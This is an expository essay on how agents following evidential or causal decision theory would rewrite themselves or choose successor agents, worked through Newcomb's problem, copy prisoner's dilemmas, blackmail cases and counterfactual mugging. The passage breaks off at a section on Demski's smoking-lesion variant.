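# Self-modification and successor agents under evidential decision theory

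## Evidential reasoning, correlated agents and the choice of a successor

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) considers how well things would probably go given that it takes each available action, and chooses the action with the best expected outcome. Under the main rival theory, causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what each action would cause. The two theories agree on most everyday choices, but they can differ when a choice is evidence about something the agent cannot affect, such as the choice of a distant agent who reasons in much the same way.

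An agent that can rewrite itself, or build another agent to act in its place, must decide how the later agent will choose, and therefore whom that agent will help. Philosophers have argued over EDT and CDT for more than fifty years, but the literature on what an EDT agent would turn itself into is newer and much smaller. Much of it consists of forum posts, and the central argument comes from a single blog post by Lukas Finnveden.

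### The two rules

Under both rules an agent maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. An EDT agent scores an action *a* as follows:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and P(o | a) is the probability of *o* given that the agent does *a*. A CDT agent uses the same formula but replaces P(o | a) with the probability that *o* would occur if the agent were to do *a*, holding fixed everything the action cannot influence. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, attribute the whole disagreement between EDT and CDT to this term.

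Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960, pulls the rules apart. In the version in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a transparent box holds £1,000 and a closed box holds either £1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both. The night before, a predictor scanned the agent's brain, and she put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to leave the other one behind. Suppose the agent is 95% confident that she predicted correctly. The EDT scores are then:

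- closed box alone: 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000
- both boxes: 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

So the EDT agent takes only the closed box. The CDT agent reasons that the million is either already there or not. If *p* is the probability that it is there, the closed box is worth 1,000,000*p* and both boxes are worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so the CDT agent takes both whatever *p* is. The rules diverge even when the predictor is far from perfect. With these sums, an EDT agent gives up the £1,000 if it thinks her accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

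Philosophers remain split on which agent chooses well. Most people who take one box get a million and most who take both get a thousand, which looks like a strong argument for taking one box. Against this, Schwarz imagines a friend who can see into the closed box and will advise taking both, whatever she sees there. We don't have to settle this dispute to ask what an EDT agent would do if it could rewrite itself, though the answer will interest people more if they think EDT has some merit.

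An old objection to EDT, which bears on what follows, supposes that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. Smoking is then evidence that the smoker has the gene, and so that she is more likely to get cancer, and EDT seems to require her to give up a harmless pleasure. Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which holds that her craving already gives her all the available evidence about the gene, so smoking adds none. If the defence works, an EDT agent should give weight to a correlation only when it remains after accounting for everything the agent already knows about itself.

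### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In the version in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The players are identical deterministic agents, and each knows the other is identical.

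A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability *p* to its copy cooperating. Its expected payoff is then 2*p* if it cooperates and 2*p* + 1 if it defects, so both it and its copy defect and get 1 each. An EDT agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of its copy's choice. It therefore compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

The argument does not require the other player to be an exact copy. Let *m* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whether that is to cooperate or to defect. Cooperation then has an EDT score of 2*m*, and defection has a score of 3(1 − *m*) + *m*, or 3 − 2*m*, so cooperation scores higher when *m* is above three quarters. Soares and Fallenstein judge it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who matches 90% of the time, where cooperation scores 1.8 and defection 1.2. At 70%, cooperation scores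 1.4 and defection 1.6, so the EDT agent defects.

The near-copy differs from Newcomb's predictor in one respect that matters later. The predictor formed a view of the agent and acted on it. The near-copy has no view of the agent's particular choice; the two merely reason alike. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, sets prediction aside and studies correlation through similar reasoning alone, for which he needs a measure of how much one agent's choice tells it about another's. For agents A and B he uses the difference between two conditional probabilities:

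d(B | A) = p(B does x′ | A does x) − p(B does x′ | A does y)

Here *x* and *y* are two actions open to A, *x′* is B's counterpart of *x*, and the probabilities are A's own. This quantity is usually called A's acausal influence on B, although A has no causal effect on B. For example, in a variant of the dilemma in Schwarz, a prisoner is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. The probability that her partner stays silent is then 0.8 if she stays silent and 0.2 if she confesses, so d = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If her partner were a perfect copy of her, d would be 1.

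The quantity d is different from the chance that two agents will act alike, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose A is 95% sure that B will cooperate, and would be just as sure after learning that A itself was going to defect. If A cooperates, the two will very probably match, yet d is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, because A's cooperation gives A no evidence about whether B will cooperate.

The measure also gives a simple test for when cooperation is worthwhile. Suppose A and B can each pay $1 to send the other $3. If A pays, it loses $1 and expects $3 times the probability that B pays given that A pays. If A keeps its dollar, it expects $3 times the probability that B pays given that A doesn't. The difference between these probabilities is d, so paying is better exactly when d × $3 > $1, that is, when d is above a third. Paying is 80 cents better for A than keeping the dollar at d = 0.6, and 70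 cents worse at d = 0.1. The dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 3 has the same structure. Cooperating there lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so the threshold is d = ½, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of a three-quarters chance of a match.

All of this depends on A's beliefs. B may hold different beliefs, so d(B | A) and d(A | B) may differ. If A is already certain that it will do *x*, then *y* has probability zero and the second term is undefined. Conditional probabilities can also mislead. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost sure to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had corrupted it. Taking the best action would be evidence of damage, so the agent may avoid it. Finnveden excludes such cases by assuming that his agents' choices correlate only because the agents think they may be running similar algorithms.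 He adds that his results would probably fail for arbitrary priors (the probabilities an agent starts from) that contain unjustified correlations.

### Parents, successors and policies

So far, each agent has made one choice and faced the result. Now suppose Alice knows on Monday that someone will play a prisoner's dilemma on her behalf on Tuesday. Overnight, she could rewrite her own decision procedure, build a machine to play in her place, or sign a contract with a penalty large enough to rule out one of the two moves.

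On Monday, Alice evaluates these options in the same way. Each one determines what happens on Tuesday in response to whatever has turned up by then. If two options would lead to the same actions in the same circumstances, require the same resources and look the same to everyone else, the formula gives them the same score. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent that acts on Tuesday is still Alice. She is choosing a *policy*, a rule that specifies what an agent does after each possible observation. The agent that makes this choice is the *parent*, and the agent that acts afterwards is the *successor*, even when the successor is only Alice with new code.

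The condition about how things look to others matters because, if Bob can inspect Alice's machine before he moves, building it may change what he does. Alice must count that effect when deciding whether to build it. The treatment also assumes that the parent can choose freely among successors and that the successor will carry out the policy, but in practice people can break contracts and machines can malfunction.

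For any decision rule X, such as CDT or EDT, *son-of-X* is the agent that an X agent would turn itself into if it could choose freely. The forum post *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* equates becoming son-of-X with taking the earliest opportunity to commit to the policy that is best by one's current beliefs. The term specifies an agent's origin but not its behavior, so one has to work through the EDT agent's calculation case by case to find out how son-of-EDT behaves.

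Sometimes the result of the calculation is X itself, and the agent keeps its rule. But a CDT agent that expects to face predictors or copies of itself in future would prefer to follow a different rule when it meets them, though it would still apply CDT to dilemmas already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT because they think an agent using a correct theory of rational choice should want to keep using it. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that CDT agents are inconsistent over time and hold that this is rational.

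A parent often wants a different successor because of what the successor will know. An *updateful* agent chooses using beliefs updated on everything it has observed, so every probability in its formula is conditional on those observations as well as on the action. Standard EDT and CDT are both updateful.

An *updateless* agent follows the policy that was best according to its prior, which here means the probabilities it held before making its observations. It will therefore sometimes take an action that is a loss according to its current beliefs. Theorists disagree about which earlier beliefs should count as the prior.

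Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows the gap between updateful and updateless agents. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city if it promises to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the promise, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of being left behind at the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once in the city, an updateful agent keeps the money under either EDT or CDT, because it has already been rescued. It could foresee this in the desert, so it could not honestly promise to pay, and the driver would most likely have left it there. If the driver leaves anyone she believes is lying, then from the desert a policy of paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, or about $11,000, compared with $990,000 for a policy of keeping the money. An updateless agent therefore pays. An updateful agent would also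 pay if it had managed to bind itself while still in the desert, which means that it would have wanted a successor that decides differently.

An agent that binds itself to a policy is less updateless than one that was updateless from the start, because the parent picks the policy that is best by what it believes when it rewrites itself. *Disentangling four motivations* presents this as the main limit of the approach, since becoming son-of-X cannot justify ignoring any fact that the agent already knew at that point.

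Correlations between agents can also change across the handover, because the successor may run a different procedure from its parent or may have seen things its parent had not. Suppose Alice is an EDT agent who on Monday estimates d = 0.6 for Bob and d = 0 for Carol. She is about to build a machine that will reason more as Carol does, and on Tuesday its own estimates will be 0 for Bob and 0.6 for Carol. Assume that Bob and Carol share these estimates of their correlations with Alice and with the machine, and that everyone can pay $1 to send $3 to anyone else. If the machine is an ordinary EDT agent, it will send money to Carol but not to Bob. However, Alice's decision to build such a machine gives her no evidence about what Carol will do, since her choices are correlated with Bob's instead.

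Whose correlations should guide a successor once its parent is gone: the parent's when it chose the successor, the successor's own when it acts, or nobody's? Finnveden argues that Alice would want her successor to keep helping the agents with whom she was correlated. A CDT parent would see no point in having its successor act on a correlation that the parent's choice does not cause. Both answers depend on what the parent believes when it chooses and on what others can observe of the result.

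## A causal agent that rewrites itself before meeting its copy

A CDT agent that expects to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself has a reason to stop following CDT, but the reason disappears once the copy exists. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a case in four steps. At step 1, a CDT agent can rewrite its decision procedure. At step 2, someone copies the agent. At step 3, the agent and the copy can each rewrite themselves, and at step 4 they play the dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

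### Before and after the copying

At step 1, the agent can predict that if it keeps its current rule, the copy will follow CDT too, both will defect, and the agent will get 1. If it instead rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the new code, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so a CDT agent takes that cooperation into account. It would give up anything less than 1 unit of utility to rewrite itself.

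Suppose the agent missed that chance and has reached step 3. The copy already exists, so the agent can't change the copy's code by rewriting its own. Whatever the copy chooses, defecting gets the agent 1 more than cooperating, as in the ordinary dilemma, so the agent declines to rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way and also declines, so each gets 1. The agent would even pay up to 1 unit to stop someone else from making the change it would have paid for at step 1.

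The result at step 1 depends on the new code being unable to detect which body it is running in. If it could, a selfish parent would do better to write "cooperate if you are the copy, defect if you are the original", which would give the original 3. Soares and Fallenstein rule this out by making the players identical and deterministic. A parent that cared equally about both bodies would also choose mutual cooperation, because it gives a total of 4, while one-sided defection gives only 3.

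A similar reversal happens in Newcomb's problem. In an example from Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a CDT agent that knows the predictor is coming pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it pays another $100 to do so, even though it believes the predictor foresaw this and left the other box empty.

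The agent's preferences stay the same throughout, so they can't explain why it reverses itself. Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal with the term *optimization target*, which covers both an agent's preferences and its method for working out what would happen if it acted differently. At step 1, a CDT agent imagines changing its code while the copy's code still depends on its own, but at step 3 it imagines the copy's code staying fixed. Its optimization target has therefore changed, and at step 1 the agent would give something up to prevent that change.

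They use the case to argue against leaving an AI system to repair its own decision theory. An agent's incentive to get better at hitting its current target gives it no incentive to replace that target with a better one. What a CDT agent would end up with depends on the successor it would choose.

### What son-of-CDT does

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent that could turn itself into anything would become an agent that always takes the action the original judged best, by causal reasoning, at the moment of rewriting. This successor, son-of-CDT, would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that began after the rewrite but would still do badly in those that had already begun.

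In Arbital's account, the agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and faces Newcomb's problem later that morning. The rewritten agent takes only the closed box if the predictor uses a brain scan taken at 8am, but takes both boxes if the scan was taken at 6am, even though the predictor foresaw exactly which algorithm the agent would be running. Likewise, the rewritten agent cooperates with a clone made after 7am but defects against one made at 6am, even though the earlier clone will have rewritten itself in the same way.

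Arbital describes the result as logical decision theory (LDT) for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for earlier ones. LDT is a family of rules under which an agent chooses as if it were setting its decision algorithm's output everywhere that algorithm runs. Like an EDT agent, an LDT agent cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy.

Clock time is only a stand-in for causal order. Arbital's *Son of CDT* defines the successor as acting as if it controls whatever is both correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. A prediction made at 9am from a 6am scan fails this test, even though it comes after the rewrite. The choice of a distant agent that merely reasons in a similar way also fails, whenever that agent chooses, because the rewrite has no effect on it. If son-of-CDT builds further agents, they all consider whether a predictor's knowledge is downstream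 of the moment when the first CDT agent wrote code, and ignore the moment of their own creation.

The philosopher Burgess had drawn much the same distinction in 2004. In *The Newcomb problem*, he separates the stage before the predictor gets the information it will use from the stage after. In the earlier stage, you can still influence whether the million goes into the box, and you should commit yourself to taking one box. In the later stage, Burgess argues, the evidence unequivocally supports taking both. Soares and Fallenstein cite him for the point that a CDT agent will pay to commit itself in advance.

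One participant in a forum exchange about Arbital's account of son-of-CDT questioned this description. The participant imagined a CDT agent that wants to cause as many paperclips as possible and can hand control to either the mixed successor that Arbital describes or a full LDT agent. The full LDT agent would take one box even if the predictor had made its prediction before the handover, so it would tend to be richer and make more paperclips. The participant asked why the CDT agent wouldn't choose the full LDT agent.

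Another participant replied that a CDT agent compares successors while holding past predictions fixed. With the contents of the box fixed, a successor that takes one box leaves $1,000 behind. The reply also treated a self-modifying agent as a chain of agents, each choosing which agent will act next. Neither CDT nor LDT gives special weight to whether a choice takes effect inside or outside the agent's head, so a CDT agent that would refuse to become a full LDT agent should also refuse to build one.

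The objector then conceded that he had assumed the predictor would revise its prediction when the new agent appeared. Under that assumption, the handover affects the prediction, so Arbital's mixed successor also takes one box. The reply seems right to me, but it doesn't establish that son-of-CDT matches LDT on every correlation formed after the rewrite.

A selfish parent that could write code to tell the original from the copy would want the copy to cooperate and the original to defect. In Arbital's summary, however, the rewritten agent cooperates with its later clones. The definition based on a single causal calculation at the moment of rewriting is safer because it covers cases like the selfish parent's.

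### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that doing badly only in problems that began in its past can still harm an agent, because anyone who holds the agent's original source code can put it into such a problem at any time. They describe a case called Retro Blackmail.

An honest researcher has a computer virus that would cost a wealthy AI agent and the researcher $150 million each. Once the researcher deploys the virus, only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it. The researcher dislikes risk and will deploy the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. To predict what the agent will do, the researcher uses a copy of its original source code. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the researcher decides whether to deploy the virus, the agent has an opportunity to install a patch that would make it refuse to pay. The researcher takes this opportunity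 into account.

Once the virus is live, an unpatched CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. A patched agent refuses. The agent's losses are therefore:

| | Researcher deploys the virus | Researcher does not deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | $150 million | nothing |
| Agent declines the patch | $100 million | nothing |

A CDT agent reasons that the researcher makes the prediction by running the original code, and that its own decision about the patch has no effect on that run. Let *q* be the probability that the researcher will deploy the virus. The patch has an expected cost of 150*q* million dollars and declining it has an expected cost of 100*q* million, so declining is better whenever *q* is above zero. The researcher can work this out from the code, so the researcher deploys the virus and collects the money.

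The agent calculates that the patch would leave it 50*q* million dollars worse off, or $50 million if it is certain that the researcher will deploy the virus. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say it could be willing to pay $49 million to avoid the patch. An agent that did so would lose $149 million in total, while an agent whose original code led it to install the patch would lose nothing.

Letting the agent install the patch earlier would not help. Even before the researcher has seen the code, a CDT agent regards any future run of its original code as independent of what it does now. In the ordinary version of the blackmail, by contrast, the researcher predicts from the agent's current code, so a CDT agent that knew someone was about to steal that code would pay to bind itself first.

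Having the agent choose whole policies instead of single acts is not enough either. Soares and Fallenstein find that a CDT agent modified in this way escapes the ordinary blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it treats the researcher's run of its code as independent. An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, considers what follows if its algorithm outputs "refuse" everywhere it runs. The researcher's run would then also output "refuse", so the researcher would never deploy the virus. UDT needs a general account of what would follow if an algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give, and Soares and Fallenstein regard that problem as unsolved.

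### The same two problems for an EDT agent

An EDT agent doesn't need an answer to that general question, because it uses ordinary conditional probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein don't work through either problem for an EDT agent, so the calculation here applies the EDT formula to their set-ups.

In the copying case, suppose the EDT agent reaches step 3 without having rewritten itself. If it binds itself to cooperate, it expects that its copy has done the same, and so expects a payoff of 2. If it binds itself to defect, it expects 1. If it does nothing, it will still be an EDT agent at step 4, so it will cooperate with its copy and get 2. It is therefore indifferent between binding itself to cooperate and staying as it is, and the same is true at step 1. If rewriting lowers its payoff at all, it leaves its code unchanged.

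This depends on the agent and its copy remaining closely correlated. Suppose that at step 1 the agent foresees that the two will have different experiences, and that by step 4 it will give only a 70% probability to the copy matching its choice. It would then defect and expect 1.6, as in the earlier example. Rewriting itself to cooperate before the copying guarantees it 2, so an EDT agent would now pay up to 0.4 for the rewrite. Like the CDT agent, it has a reason to act before the copy exists, but only because it expects the correlation to weaken.

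Suppose the agent in Retro Blackmail doesn't yet know what the researcher has predicted. Its decision about the patch is evidence about what its original code leads to, and therefore about what the researcher found by running that code. With a perfect predictor, installing the patch means the researcher predicted a refusal and won't deploy the virus, while declining it means the researcher predicted payment and will. The EDT agent expects to lose nothing if it installs the patch and $100 million if it declines, so it installs it. It would pay any amount under $100 million for the patch, while a CDT agent here might pay $49 million to avoid it.

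The patch can be worthwhile even if the predictor is imperfect. If the researcher's forecast is correct with probability *a* whichever choice the agent makes, the expected cost is 150(1 − *a*) million dollars with the patch and 100*a* million without it. The patch is better when *a* is above 0.6. At 90% accuracy, the expected costs are $15 million and $90 million, respectively.

Suppose the agent learns, before it decides, that the researcher has predicted payment and will certainly deploy the virus. Installing the patch is then no longer evidence that the virus will stay unused. The agent expects to lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it, so it declines the patch, as a CDT agent would. It must still allow a small chance that the researcher has made a mistake, to keep the conditional probabilities defined. An agent that could run its own original code and see the result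 would be in the same position without being told the prediction.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem that divides the theories similarly. The predictor makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't influence that prediction even if it can bind itself, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. An EDT agent still treats its choice as evidence about the prediction and takes one box. Meacham adds a variant in which the agent's initial beliefs include what is in the boxes. There, the EDT agent takes both boxes too, since it never expects one-boxing to make it rich.

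Soares and Fallenstein remark only briefly that EDT suffers from a similar instability under self-modification, "for similar reasons". If the derivation above is right, the instability they demonstrate for CDT does not carry over to EDT. An EDT agent keeps taking a copy into account even if the copy already exists, and a prediction even if someone made it from the agent's old code, until it learns something that removes the correlation. The reasons are similar in the sense that an EDT agent's probabilities also change over time, and its earlier self may want to stop those changes from altering its behaviour. In the ordinary blackmail case, for example, an EDT agent pays once the researcher has deployed the virus, but beforehand it would have chosen a successor that refuses.

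### Rules that do not recommend themselves

Philosophers discussed this kind of instability well before anyone applied the idea to self-modifying software. Meacham quotes a 1982 passage in which Brian Skyrms points out that choosing a decision rule for a sequence of problems is itself a decision problem. Skyrms calls the sequence a world and the choice of rule the world decision problem. For a given world, a rule may recommend itself or a conflicting rule.

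Meacham turns this into a test that uses a decision rule to rank all complete strategies. Given an agent's beliefs and values, the rule is self-recommending if the strategies that describe how its followers might behave are among those it ranks best. He doesn't expect any rule to pass for every agent. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, but also knows she will forget this before she can bet, would rather have a future self who always bets on heads. The problem is her memory, so this preference gives her no reason to doubt her decision rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect to update their beliefs in the standard way, keep the same values and follow the rule.

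EDT fails even this restricted test. Meacham's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An EDT agent takes both boxes once it has seen what is in them, because its choice can no longer be evidence about their contents. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million, so EDT agents tend to get $1,000. An agent disposed to take only the first box, whatever it sees, tends to get the million. Before it sees the boxes, an EDT agent therefore ranks that disposition above its own.

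For CDT, Meacham uses a case with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden and lose 10 units. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she gains by accepting each one and ends up 9 units worse off than if she had refused them all. A rule that had her take the first hundred pieces and stop would give her almost the whole apple. An EDT agent also accepts every piece if it regards its decisions about different pieces as independent.

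Both agents would escape these cases if they could bind themselves early enough. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who devised the apple case in 2004, conclude that the fault lies in Eve's inability to bind herself, not in her decision rule. Meacham disagrees because an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse the rule for doing badly in the original one. He accepts the weaker claim that a bad result doesn't count against a rule if no rule could avoid it without binding, but in these cases other rules do avoid it.

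Arbital considers a decision theory seriously defective if its followers would immediately replace it, especially if those followers are software that can edit itself. But recommending itself isn't enough to make a theory good. In Arbital's own example, an agent that always chooses the alphabetically first option would keep Alphabetical Decision Theory rather than switch to Causal Decision Theory.

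Under Meacham's cohesive decision theory, an agent should do whatever it would have bound itself to do, judged by its initial beliefs and values. The theory's causal and evidential versions recommend different actions in Retro Blackmail. An agent following the causal version would still decline the patch, for the reason Soares and Fallenstein give about CDT agents that choose policies. An agent following the evidential version would install it even after learning that the researcher had predicted payment, as long as its initial beliefs did not already include that prediction. Meacham considers several candidates for those initial beliefs and prefers the beliefs an agent ought to have with no evidence to the ones it happened to start with.

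## An evidential agent that binds itself against blackmail

An EDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself when it foresees that a later observation will lead it to act against its present interests. In Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail case, the agent gains almost $100 million by rewriting itself. It has no need to rewrite itself before it plays against an exact copy, because it will cooperate anyway.

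### Evidential Blackmail

A wealthy AI agent plays the stock market. Rumours are circulating about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and the agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. She also has the agent's source code, from which she can predict its behaviour perfectly. She will write to the agent and ask for $100 million in two situations:

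- there is no scandal, and she predicts that the agent will pay
- there is a scandal, and she predicts that the agent will refuse

In her message she explains this whole procedure but doesn't reveal which situation has arisen. Unlike the researcher with the virus, she makes no threat, and the payment has no effect on the scandal. Later writers call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operator for "exactly one of these is true".

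Once the message arrives, the EDT agent reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. A CDT agent refuses, because paying can't prevent a scandal.

Before any message arrives, the EDT agent would rather be an agent that refuses:

| | Agent that pays | Agent that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Scandal (0.4%) | no message, loses $150 million | message, loses $150 million |
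| No scandal (99.6%) | message, loses $100 million | no message, loses nothing |
| Expected loss | $100.2 million | $0.6 million |

The chance of a scandal is the same whether the agent's policy is to pay or to refuse, because the policy carries no information about the chief executive until a message arrives. In a thousand such cases, about four would involve a scandal. An agent that refuses hears from the researcher only in those four, so for that agent a message always means there is a scandal. An agent that pays hears from her in the other 996 and gives her $100 million each time. Refusing is therefore correlated with a scandal only once a message has arrived.

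Binding itself to refuse is therefore worth $99.6 million to the agent. A contract that makes it forfeit $60 million whenever it pays the researcher would be enough. Once a message has arrived, paying would then cost the agent $160 million and refusing would cost $150 million, so it would refuse while still following EDT. As in Retro Blackmail, the agent would bind itself even after the researcher had read its code, since its decision is evidence about what she found there. But it must do so before it sees the message, because after that, binding itself to refuse would be proof of a scandal.

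The case relies on a near-perfect predictor much more than Newcomb's problem does. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability *a*, whether or not there is a scandal. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a scandal, given that the agent receives a message and refuses, is:

0.004a / (0.004a + 0.996(1 − a))

At 99% accuracy this is only about 28%, because scandals are so rare that most of the messages a refusing agent received would result from the researcher's mistakes. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $43 million, so even an ordinary EDT agent refuses and has no reason to bind itself. The agent pays only if it thinks the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%, whereas an accuracy of 50.05% was enough for it to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

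### Counterfactual mugging

An observation can also remove a correlation, and the agent may then refuse a payment that it would earlier have wanted to make. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a forum post, gives the best-known example. Omega, an honest and highly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails.

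Suppose the coin has landed tails and Omega has asked for the money. The agent will never see the $10,000, whatever it does. Paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so an EDT agent refuses, as does a CDT agent. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing is worth nothing, so an EDT agent that knew about the game in advance would pay up to $4,950 to bind itself to paying Omega. Nesov suggests a contract under which the agent loses $1,000 to a third party if it doesn't pay Omega. If the coin landed tails, the agent would then pay Omega $100 to avoid losing $1,000.

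In his own version, however, the agent learns about the game only after the coin has landed, so it has no chance to sign anything. It could profit only if it had already bound itself to a general policy that covered offers it hadn't heard of. Whether that is wise depends on which offers are likely. One commenter imagined a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*. Paying is better only when *p* is below about 33%.

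An EDT parent that expected both Evidential Blackmail and Omega's game would thus want a successor that refuses the researcher and pays Omega. If the parent remained an ordinary EDT agent, it would pay the researcher and refuse to pay Omega.

### Would the successor be a timeless decision-maker?

Yudkowsky (2010) claims in *Timeless Decision Theory* that an evidential or causal agent, given the option, would imitate a timeless decision-maker on a large class of problems. Timeless decision theory is an early member of the LDT family, so an agent that follows it considers what would follow from each possible output of its computation, wherever that computation runs.

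The class consists of what Yudkowsky calls decision-determined problems. The payoff in these problems depends only on what the agent decides, or would decide in situations that may never arise, and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem qualifies because the predictor fills the closed box for anyone she expects to leave the $1,000 behind, whatever their reasons. A problem that rewards agents for deliberating in alphabetical order would not qualify.

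The claim is plausible because an agent choosing a policy in advance should want the one with the best payoff, and in these problems its decision rule affects the payoff only through the policy it chooses. Retro Blackmail is already an exception for CDT. The problem seems to be decision-determined, since the researcher cares only about whether the agent will pay, yet a CDT agent declines the patch.

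In Evidential Blackmail, whether there is a scandal doesn't depend on the output of the agent's computation, so a timeless decision-maker refuses to pay. An EDT agent that binds itself early enough also refuses.

Counterfactual mugging fits less well. It is also decision-determined, and an EDT agent would bind itself to pay. But a timeless decision-maker still updates on what it sees. Once it knows the coin landed tails, no output of its computation will bring it the $10,000, so it has no reason to pay. In a 2009 forum discussion, Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no general theory under which an agent would pay Omega. He later credited Wei Dai with a possible solution. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced UDT, uses counterfactual mugging as its first example and describes an agent that does no explicit updating.

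An EDT agent that expected to meet Omega would therefore prefer to become an updateless agent. Yudkowsky describes an idealised agent, Gloria, who always has the disposition with the best payoff in a decision-determined problem. An EDT agent facing either of these two cases would want its successor to behave like Gloria, but a timeless decision-maker is a good substitute for her only in the first case.

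### What self-knowledge can repair

Defenders of EDT could object that binding is unnecessary in many of the cases where the theory seems to go wrong, because an agent that knows itself well enough won't be misled. Their standard example is the smoking problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of other people get. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and survival at $1,000,000. An EDT agent that can't tell whether it has the lesion will give up smoking if smoking would raise the probability of the lesion by just over 0.1 percentage points.

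The tickle defence removes this worry if the agent can feel its own craving. The forum post *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* argues that cancer is correlated with enjoying smoking and not with the act itself, so EDT lets the agent smoke.

This reply is a problem for anyone who likes what EDT recommends elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT which smokes for this reason also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent already knows the inclination that the predictor detected, its final choice provides no further evidence about the closed box. A similar argument undermines cooperation with a near-copy. If introspection could remove every non-causal correlation between two agents, an EDT agent would have no acausal reason to help anyone. Anyone who wants EDT agents to cooperate must therefore hold that some of these correlations remain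 after introspection.

In Evidential Blackmail, the correlation between refusing and there being a scandal survives, and Soares and Fallenstein present it as a case where the philosopher Ellery Eells's version of the tickle defence doesn't apply. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion acts through a craving, so an agent that can feel the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from its own smoking. The blackmailing researcher predicts the act itself. However well the agent understands its motives, a message followed by a refusal means that there is a scandal, because otherwise she wouldn't have written. Even if the agent is almost certain that it will pay, refusing still has an expected cost of $150 million as long as she would have foreseen an unlikely refusal, so the agent still pays.

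The defence also fails if the agent can't detect the relevant craving, but binding may still work. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb's Soda problem, an experimenter gives each volunteer one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other for vanilla. Everyone who drank the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and everyone who chooses vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. Of those who choose each flavour, 90% drank the matching soda.

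After drinking, an EDT agent expects $900,000 if it chooses chocolate ice cream and $101,000 if it chooses vanilla, so it chooses chocolate. Before drinking, the soda hasn't influenced the agent, so a commitment isn't evidence about which soda it will get. It has a 50% chance of getting the chocolate soda either way. Committing to vanilla is therefore worth $501,000 and committing to chocolate is worth $500,000, so the agent would pay up to $1,000 to bind itself to vanilla.

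### Robots that do not know what they like

If the hidden cause has been influencing the agent from the start, there is no such earlier moment. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (Demski, 2017) constructs a case of this kind. Demski considers the original smoking problem ill-posed because it assumes that agents with the lesion are more likely to smoke, although EDT agents who understood the problem would all abstain. He also doesn't think Evidential Blackmail gives a reason to prefer CDT to EDT, since an EDT agent that chooses its policy in advance already refuses to pay.

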